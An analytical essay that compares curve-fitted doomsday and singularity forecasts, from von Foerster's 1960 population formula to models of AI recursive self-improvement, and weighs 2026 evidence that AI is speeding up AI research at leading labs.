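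The exact day was a joke, as November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. A hundredth of a year is between three and four days, so 2026.87 points to the middle of November but not to a particular day. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen on both the birthday and the authors' stated error of five and a half years either way, which gives a range from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032.

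Readers still disagree about how much of the rest was a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* took von Foerster's equations seriously and presented him as the latest man to warn of extinction. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the article with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, and reads it as showing that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and is less sure. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), he found that von Foerster and his coauthors had first planned for humanity to "choke" to death, before they settled on the funnier line that people would be "squeezed to death". Von Foerster also wrote a withering rebuttal to a letter that *Science* planned to print, and had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was itself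 a joke.

The article also runs the formula backwards for fun and finds that the first human being must have lived about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. Its subtitle is conditional, saying that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Even a reader who misses all the humour should see that the article describes what follows from a trend and pleads for something to be done about it.

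People did do something. The table compares the formula with the actual population, both in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 |

Even if doomsday is moved to the late end of the error range, from 2026.87 to 2032.37, and the other constants are unchanged, the formula's estimate for 2025 is still too high, at about 25 billion people.

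Commentators disagree about when the formula went wrong. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) says it tracked the population closely until the late 1970s. MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that in 1994 the real population was ahead of schedule. These accounts can all be roughly right, because the population first moved ahead of the formula and the formula later caught up. For 1975 the formula gives 3.6 billion people, when the real number was about 4 billion. For 1994 it gives 5.6 billion, which is very close to the truth. But by then the formula implied growth of 3% a year, whereas the real population grew by an average of 1.4% a year as it doubled from 4 to 8 billion between 1974 and 2022. So in the year when the totals agreed best, the formula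 had the growth rate wrong by a factor of about two, an error that checking only the totals would have missed.

The trend broke because people started having fewer children. According to TechSpot, the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s, only a few years after the article appeared, and by the 1980s fertility in developed countries was too low to replace each generation. Hart reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and that annual births have fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people. The article had recommended almost exactly these changes, halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to just above two children. It described a "people-stat" that would hold the population steady the way a thermostat holds a temperature.

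They didn't say who would operate it. MacEachern asks whether they had birth control or coercion in mind, and prints part of a letter that a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, sent to von Foerster that November. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". Her prediction turned out to be more accurate than the formula's, and she explained what would slow growth. Cohen, writing in hindsight, also says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families.

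*Science* marked the approaching date in October 2026 with a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha credits Birchenall with recovering what was new in the model, along with its successes and its final failure, but complains that he missed the irony. A TechSpot report that links to the retrospective adds two points about the evidence. First, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that growth rates had risen with population over roughly a million years, but adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens that relationship, because the recent decades, though few, have by far the largest populations. Second, the oldest figures combine thin archaeological evidence with assumptions about technology, land use and population density. If the people who compiled them assumed that population grew in step with technology, part of the fitted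 curve reflects that assumption.

### A date from any rising series

The success of a fit like von Foerster's looks less impressive once one sees how easily the formula produces a doomsday. Take the simplest case, in which e is exactly 1 and the formula is N = K/(D − t), where D is the date of infinity and K is a constant. Two measurements are enough to calculate D:

D = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × N₁/(N₂ − N₁)

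If the second measurement is larger than the first, D always falls a finite time after the second. For a boy who is 102 centimetres tall at age four and 115 at six, the formula gives an infinite height before he turns 22. For a savings account that pays fixed interest and grows from 100 to 200 between 2000 and 2020, it gives an infinite balance in 2040.

A sceptic can expose the mistake by waiting. By 2040 the account holds 400, and the same calculation gives 2060. The predicted date moves a year later with every year that passes, because the growth was exponential all along. The boy's date moves too. At two he was 87 centimetres tall, and his figures for two and four put the catastrophe at fifteen and a half. If growth were hyperbolic, the date would stay the same as new figures came in.

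Hart's population figures give a mixed result on this check. The doubling that ended in 1926 implies an infinite population in 2047, the next one, which ended in 1974, implies 2022, and the one that ended in 2022 implies 2070. Von Foerster and his colleagues had jokingly applied a version of the check themselves, calculating that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their calculation was fairly good evidence that the pattern had been real until 1960, but it had no bearing on whether the pattern would continue.

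They had also estimated e from the data, which gave their method some protection. Had they fitted the formula to the growth of a savings account, e would have come out close to 0 and the predicted doomsday would have been too distant for a sensible reader to take seriously. But the formula could only produce a nearer or more distant doomsday, never a levelling-off, so it still partly presupposed the shape of the future.

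Different data series also give different dates for the singularity. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits a hyperbola to estimates of world output over many centuries, and the curve reaches infinity in 1972. Actual output began to diverge from the curve around 1955.

### Letting the data choose the exponent

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to extend the curve. Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE or earlier to the present. He estimated the exponent from the data, so it could have been 0, meaning a constant growth rate, or negative, meaning a slowing one.

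Roodman's equation also includes random shocks, whereas in von Foerster's the present size of the population determines its whole future. With shocks, each starting point leads to a range of possible paths, and Roodman can assess how surprising the actual one was. He estimated an exponent above 0. In the technical version, Roodman (2026) reports that the fit makes an explosion of world output "all but inevitable", with 2047 as the median year. The same model gives even odds that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, roughly ten times its recent pace.

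The near-certainty is less informative than it sounds, because once the exponent is above 0 and stays there, nearly every simulated path eventually explodes, and bad luck only delays it. The model assumes that one exponent can describe hunter-gatherers, medieval farmers and the modern economy, which remains uncertain. Roodman reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted distributions. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about a fifth of outcomes should land in that range, so this result shows that the model closely fits data it had already used, but it is little evidence of how well the model predicts.

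The data are a problem here too. Nobody recorded the world's output in 5000 BCE, so estimates for that period largely multiply a guessed population by a guessed income close to subsistence. The early part of Roodman's curve is therefore more or less the population curve again, and the same doubts apply to it.

A reader commenting on an online copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* objected that Kremer's relationship also fitted the past well, until people at some level of income stopped turning economic gains into more children. The commenter thought it natural for models of early growth to stop working, and not worth puzzling over for long. The objection has force because it identifies the specific link that broke. For most of history, a better way to grow wheat led to more people, and more people had more ideas. Over the last century or so, richer people have had fewer children, so economic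 gains no longer lead to more ideas by increasing the population.

Roodman's reply, which doesn't depend on the fit, is that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. If ideas raise output and higher output pays for more ideas, then e should be above 0, and growth can stay at 2% or 3% a year for ever only if the opposing forces cancel exactly. People who treat steady growth as the default therefore bear some of the burden of proof, because they are assuming a particular exponent too. Despite the 2047 date, Roodman concludes only that the world system may be less stable than the last two centuries imply. Judging by the figures, that seems right to me, although instability could end in collapse as well as explosion.

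### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next, so progress feeds on itself. He accepts that individual technologies, including each method of computing, follow an S-curve and flatten as engineers exhaust them. By then, he argues, the pressure for better machines has produced a successor with a higher ceiling. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and transistors took over.

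Kurzweil's best evidence is the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars would buy, starting with the tabulating machines of about 1900. The series runs through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil found that the whole series rose at least exponentially, and that the doubling time fell from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at its end.

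The chain of S-curves explains how exponential growth could continue after each method is exhausted, but it doesn't guarantee that growth will be exponential. If a new technology arrives every ten years and levels off at ten times the ceiling of the last, growth is tenfold per decade. If each ceiling is only ten units higher than the last, growth is linear. If each successor takes twice as long to arrive as the last, the doubling times lengthen. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on successors arriving at regular intervals with proportionally higher ceilings, and only the record of computing supports that. Other technologies have done worse. Jet airliners reached about 900 kilometres an hour in the late 1950s and cruise at much the same speed today. When Concorde retired in 2003, no faster airliner replaced it.

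Kurzweil also extended the law far beyond computing. He plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, comparing how long ago each one happened with the time until the next. With both scales logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line, and the intervals shrink towards the present.

Critics complained that he had picked the milestones by hand. People know recent history in much finer detail, so they count the Cambrian explosion, in which most major groups of animals appeared over millions of years, as one event and the telephone and the computer as two. Someone making such a list in any century would tend to find more events close to their own time. Adams's phases, for example, had shortened towards 1921.

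Kurzweil answered by assembling fifteen lists from other sources, including encyclopedias and museums, which showed the same pattern. This removes the suspicion that he chose events to fit the curve. It is a weaker defence against the complaint that recent events are recorded in more detail, because the people who drew up the lists all lived in recent times. His case is much stronger for a series with a fixed unit, such as calculations per dollar, which avoids this problem.

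### The logistic alternative

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same milestones. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to thirteen sets of them. He preferred the logistic, citing the quality of the fit and common sense, and concluded that change had already reached its maximum rate and would slow. Fitting both curves was better practice than fitting one, but Modis measured the complexity of each milestone by how soon the next one followed, assuming that all the milestones were equally important. Both axes of his graph therefore came from the same list, and the bias towards recent events affects both.

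Choosing between the two curves is hard even with perfect data. In the table, both curves start at 1 and double every year at first, but the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

The logistic curve falls short of the exponential by roughly the share of its ceiling it has already reached. In year 5 it is at 3% of its ceiling and 3% below the exponential. If the measurements were as rough as von Foerster's, with errors of about 7%, nobody could tell the curves apart until around year 6, when the logistic one has fewer than four doublings left. Raising the ceiling to a million would delay that point by about ten years and change almost nothing before it. A forecaster can infer from a good exponential fit that the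 ceiling is probably at least ten times higher than the present level, but not whether it is ten times higher or a billion.

Kurzweil replies that the logistic objection mistakes the limits of one technology for the limits of the whole series. Progress in vacuum tubes did level off, but computing continued to advance. He adds that physics sets the final limit on computation, and that this limit is so far above present machines that growth can continue well past the point where it transforms society. He still needs a reason to expect the next technology to arrive in time to sustain the trend.

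Forecasts like Modis's can also fail, because an S-curve always has a ceiling and a temporary slowdown can make it look close. One of his own curves put the ceiling of internet use near 72%, and use in the United States later passed 90%. Growth had slowed as the people who wanted a computer at home got one, and then smartphones brought in many of the rest, much as Kurzweil's chain would suggest. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed made a larger error in 1920, when they fitted a logistic curve to the American population and found a ceiling of about 197 million. The country passed that number in the 1960s and now has around 340 million people.

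### The same date as the start of a slowdown

In 2018 the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev reanalyzed the milestones, accepting nearly everything about the curve but interpreting it differently. He used Kurzweil's list and one the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently, which runs from the origin of life to the information revolution. For each list he calculated the number of milestones per year and fitted a hyperbola, a constant divided by the time left until a date D. D was about 2029 for Kurzweil's list and about 2027 for Panov's. Both fits were extremely close, and both dates are within three years of von Foerster's.

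Korotayev saw no reason to expect technological change to become many orders of magnitude faster around those years. He read the date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change would begin a long decline. Population had already followed this pattern, growing along a hyperbola for centuries and then falling below it before the date arrived. Johansen and Sornette had reached a similar view in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They found that population and economic output both pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted this as an abrupt change to a new regime. Since population growth had peaked in 1970, about eighty years before that date, they concluded that the transition had already begun.

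The agreement between Korotayev's dates and von Foerster's may owe a lot to when people drew up the lists of milestones, even though it looks like independent confirmation. The constant in both of Korotayev's fits is close to 2, which places D about two intervals after the latest events. If those events happened near the end of the twentieth century and were about fifteen years apart, D has to fall around the 2020s. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* also argues that it is a mistake to attribute the hyperbolas in milestones and population to the same process. If so, a match between their dates is not evidence for either.

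Korotayev's reading is supported by the history of population, and Kurzweil's by the history of computing. Both men accept the curve up to the late 2020s, so it cannot be used to choose between their readings. They disagree about the 2030s, when Kurzweil expects milestones to arrive ever faster and Korotayev expects the gaps between them to start widening. The next few gaps could show who was right, if someone specifies in writing beforehand what counts as a milestone.

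## The argument from self-improving AI

The case for an intelligence explosion rests on a proposed cause, Good's idea that a machine able to design machines could design a better one, so it does not need a curve fitted to the past. Von Foerster's formula failed because people started having fewer children, which nobody could have foreseen from data on population and time alone. When an argument names a cause, people can examine its steps in advance, by asking whether a more capable AI really is better at AI research and whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find. But until very recently people did all of this research, so there is little direct evidence about what happens when machines do it.

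### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) set out Good's reasoning as a formal argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
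2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. So superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries, unless a defeater gets in the way.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers claims much less than most forecasters of a singularity. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater. If he did, the conclusion would only be that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

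Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting AI at all. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. In March 2025, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) said that the latest language models were arguably human-level already by the standards of the older debate, but that no superintelligence had followed.

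The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He points out that reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at sex would not give people more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and companies build today's leading AI models this way.

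The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows nearly 14,000-fold in a hundred generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, even over infinitely many generations. Both series begin with a 10% gain, so we couldn't tell from the first round of self-improvement which one had begun.

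Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that a fairly small advantage in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence.

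Both criticisms seem right, but Chalmers has an answer to the one about intelligence, because he also restates the argument without the word. This version needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that grows along with it. This also helps answer people who deny that intelligence is a single thing, but the problem of measurement remains. A capacity that doubles with every generation on one scale rises by a single point per generation on a logarithmic version of that scale, and Chalmers accepts that a rescaled measure can make the argument fail. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

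He sorts the ways in which an explosion might fail to happen into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles.** Human intelligence may be near the upper limit, people may be unable to create anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains may diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles.** The capacity that amplifies itself may not bring other important abilities with it. Programs might become ever better at writing programs without becoming any better at biology.
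- **Manifestation obstacles.** People or machines may have the capacity to create better machines and not use it, because of disasters, shortages, disinclination or active prevention.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but thought a lack of motivation was the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. The argument does not presuppose the shape of the future, since evidence of steeply diminishing returns would change its conclusion, though Chalmers had no measurement of those returns.

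### The speed explosion and Bostrom's ratio

Machines could also speed up without becoming any cleverer. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In Yudkowsky's version, where each doubling of computing speed halves the wait for the next, the waits form a simple sum:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Chalmers thinks human brains are nowhere near the physical limits that would eventually stop the series. The sum depends on every doubling taking the same amount of research.

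In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the difficulty of research an explicit part of the formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. This makes the equation true by definition, so it predicts nothing without values for both quantities. If the system does its own design work, optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is also constant, intelligence grows exponentially. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that progress becomes easier as the system improves.

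In Thorstad's account of the model, people alone would have doubled the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system's own contribution starts out equal to theirs. With both contributing, its intelligence first doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before month 18, and becomes infinite in that month.

Bostrom defended his assumption of falling recalcitrance by appealing to Moore's law. If capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, each further unit must get easier to add. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, since the chip industry expanded its research enormously, and that more transistors don't mean proportionately more intelligence. He is right on both counts, and without falling recalcitrance, growth in Bostrom's example no longer reaches infinity in a finite time.

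### A model that can go either way

A simple equation describes research done entirely by AI:

dA/dt = A^r

A is the level of the technology, and the units of time are chosen so that the equation needs no constant. A higher A speeds up progress because it means more or better AI researchers, but it also slows progress because the easier improvements have already been made. The exponent r measures the net effect. This is von Foerster's equation with r in place of 1 + e, but r describes research instead of births and deaths.

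Solving the equation gives the time that A takes to double:

T = A^(1−r) × (2^(1−r) − 1) / (1 − r)

When r is 1, the growth rate and T are constant. Otherwise, doubling A multiplies T by 2^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to a thousandfold improvement | Years to a millionfold improvement | Long run |
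|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.2 | infinite after 7.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | steady exponential growth |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 | 101 | ever slower growth, but no ceiling |

Changing r from 0.8 to 1.2 thus shortens the time from a century to seven years. The same equation can produce an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown, so using it does not presuppose the shape of the future. The forecaster determines that shape by choosing r, and the choice needs evidence. Holding r constant is also an assumption. If improvements run out as the technology nears a physical limit, r will fall, and an explosion will level off into an S-curve.

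Researchers who estimate r usually define it as the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is 1.2, each doubling of performance takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the AI researchers are by then twice as productive, so it takes 0.89 times as long. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long. These factors differ a little from those in the table because the exponent in the equation becomes 2 − 1/r, but r = 1 still separates explosion from slowdown. The estimates below use this definition.

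### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes only the assumption that growth will then be fast and last long enough for machines to far surpass people.

Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. Advocates of a singularity typically expect machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, which would take a long period of exponential or hyperbolic growth. He notes that even a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Few quantities grow like that for long, so he considers the claim implausible from the outset and asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

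This is a fair demand, but it depends on what counts as the ordinary case. As Roodman argued about economic growth, there is no special theoretical reason to expect opposing forces to cancel exactly, and putting r well below 1 is also an assumption. Even in Thorstad's own example, steady exponential growth alone would make machines a thousand times more intelligent in twenty years, which most people would call a break in history.

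**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

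The best reply is that an explosion requires only that research capacity grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Moore's law amounted to between twenty-one and twenty-two doublings in those forty-three years, so an eighteen-fold fall in productivity means each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. In the speed explosion, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. With Bloom's figures, the second doubling takes 1.14 years instead of one, the third takes 0.65 years instead of 0.5, and the whole series takes about four years and eight months instead of four years.

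Bloom's evidence therefore implies an r of about 5 for chips, which strongly favours an explosion. The calculation leaves out factories and experiments, which do not speed up just because the researchers do. Returns to research have been much lower for drugs and crops than for chips, so the case for an explosion depends heavily on which of these fields AI research resembles.

**Bottlenecks.** If engineers speed up the parts of a program that take nine-tenths of its running time but cannot speed up the rest, the whole program becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects AI research to be limited in the same way, because it needs chips, factories, energy and minerals as well as ideas. A single step that is hard to improve would slow the whole process.

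A bottleneck sets a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives it for a case where AI can do a share α of research tasks, people must do the rest, and computing power is unlimited. Research capacity can then reach at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the amount of human labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another, and the formula applies when it is below 1. If σ is close to 0, so that no task can replace another, and AI does 90% of tasks, the ceiling is ten times L, as in Thorstad's example. If σ is 0.5, it is a hundred times L. Raise the share to 99%, and it becomes ten thousand times L. The size of the remaining human share therefore matters enormously, and the ceiling disappears if that share reaches zero.

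**Physical limits.** Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that circuits overheat when engineers pack too many together, and that a new chip factory costs billions. Most forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s or thought it had already ended. He concludes that any other route to better AI will eventually meet similar obstacles.

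Everyone in this debate accepts that growth must stop somewhere, so what matters is how far away the limit is. Davidson and his coauthors estimate that software alone could become about a trillion times more efficient. They also estimate that each jump between OpenAI's GPT models, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, needed about a thousand times more effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better software. A trillionfold gain would therefore allow only four such jumps. Nobody knows whether four jumps from human-level AI would produce a mind as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

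**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. If the pattern holds, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

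Whether growth in ability looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that had grown exponentially, and METR's time horizons are now a good candidate.

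Another reply does not depend on measuring intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, even if none of them is cleverer. Research capacity can therefore explode while individual intelligence grows slowly. But a million copies of an ordinary researcher are not a superintelligence, so anyone who uses this reply still has to show that so much research would produce one.

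### Estimates of r

In a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide AI's self-improvement into three feedback loops. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough.

| Feedback loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research on algorithms, data and training | about three months to train a new model | 50% | a trillionfold |
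| Chip technology | design of chips and of the machines that make them | many months to print new chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | mining, building and running factories | years to build a factory | 80% | a hundred-thousandfold, with energy captured on Earth |

They expect AI to automate the loops in this order, which allows for three kinds of intelligence explosion. They estimate about a 50% chance that software alone is enough for an explosion, about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops together. The last two figures include the cases in which software alone is enough. None of the estimates account for regulation, war or other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower.

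The high figure for chip production rests mostly on arithmetic. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. This alone makes r about 1, and any improvement in the robots pushes it higher. Scarcer raw materials would push it down, although Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

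For software, they had to rely on the record of past research. The research group Epoch compared research effort with efficiency gains in several areas of AI and estimated that each doubling of effort brought between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency. Davidson and Houlden (2025) included other kinds of progress, made further adjustments, and estimated 1.2 for cognitive effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and progress would soon become very slow. At the top, each would take about 0.6 times as long. The central estimate slightly favours an explosion, but the range includes both a sharp slowdown and a rapid acceleration.

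The three loops also have very different delays. Davidson and his coauthors think an explosion within days is very unlikely, since training a new model takes about three months and computing power is limited. They find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip design cannot accelerate alone, and progress starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace before the factories multiply. In the bumpy scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and stalls, and growth resumes later as chips improve. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months and helps to shorten the other delays. Someone who saw only the first year of the bumpy scenario could easily mistake it for the rapid one.

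### Whether a shortage of computing power would stop it

These estimates of r for software may be misleading if AI researchers need more and more computing power for their experiments. A company could have a million AI researchers and still make little progress if they spent most of their time waiting for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power that goes into experiments, into running the AI researchers and into training new models. Any of these could run short, and so could human labour if AI can do only part of the research.

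Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the problem. In their model, the outcome depends on σ, which here measures how well thinking can replace computing power in research. If σ is above 1, careful experimental design can make up for scarce chips, and an explosion requires the same condition as before, an r above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps useful research effort, and an explosion is possible only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

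They estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using a lot more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and researchers can replace each other. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, far above the dividing line.

But the largest models also grew during those years, and researchers may need to test ideas at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because each needed many more chips. Their estimate of σ was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra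 thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

Both results rest on 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Because the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption especially weakens the version with experiments, which holds training compute fixed. Research compute is then fixed too, so only the number of employees can vary. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The more optimistic estimate isn't very secure either. It falls to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the dividing line, when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

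The same 27 observations are thus consistent with an explosion if the researcher counts chips, but rule it out if the researcher counts experiments. A forecaster who runs only one version of the analysis has partly presupposed the answer. Research companies could settle the question with trials, for example by giving some teams more computing power and others more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials of this kind.

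### The evidence of 2026

By autumn 2026, AI was doing enough research at the leading companies for people to look for the feedback directly. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) reproduces Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work it has automated and calls the past year's change a paradigm shift.

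Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26%, which measures a share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does. Employees' impressions aren't a reliable substitute either. METR (2026) concluded in May that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

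METR then sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most direct study of the feedback so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

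METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR had no decisive evidence for this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. They moved their forecasts earlier and now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

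Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

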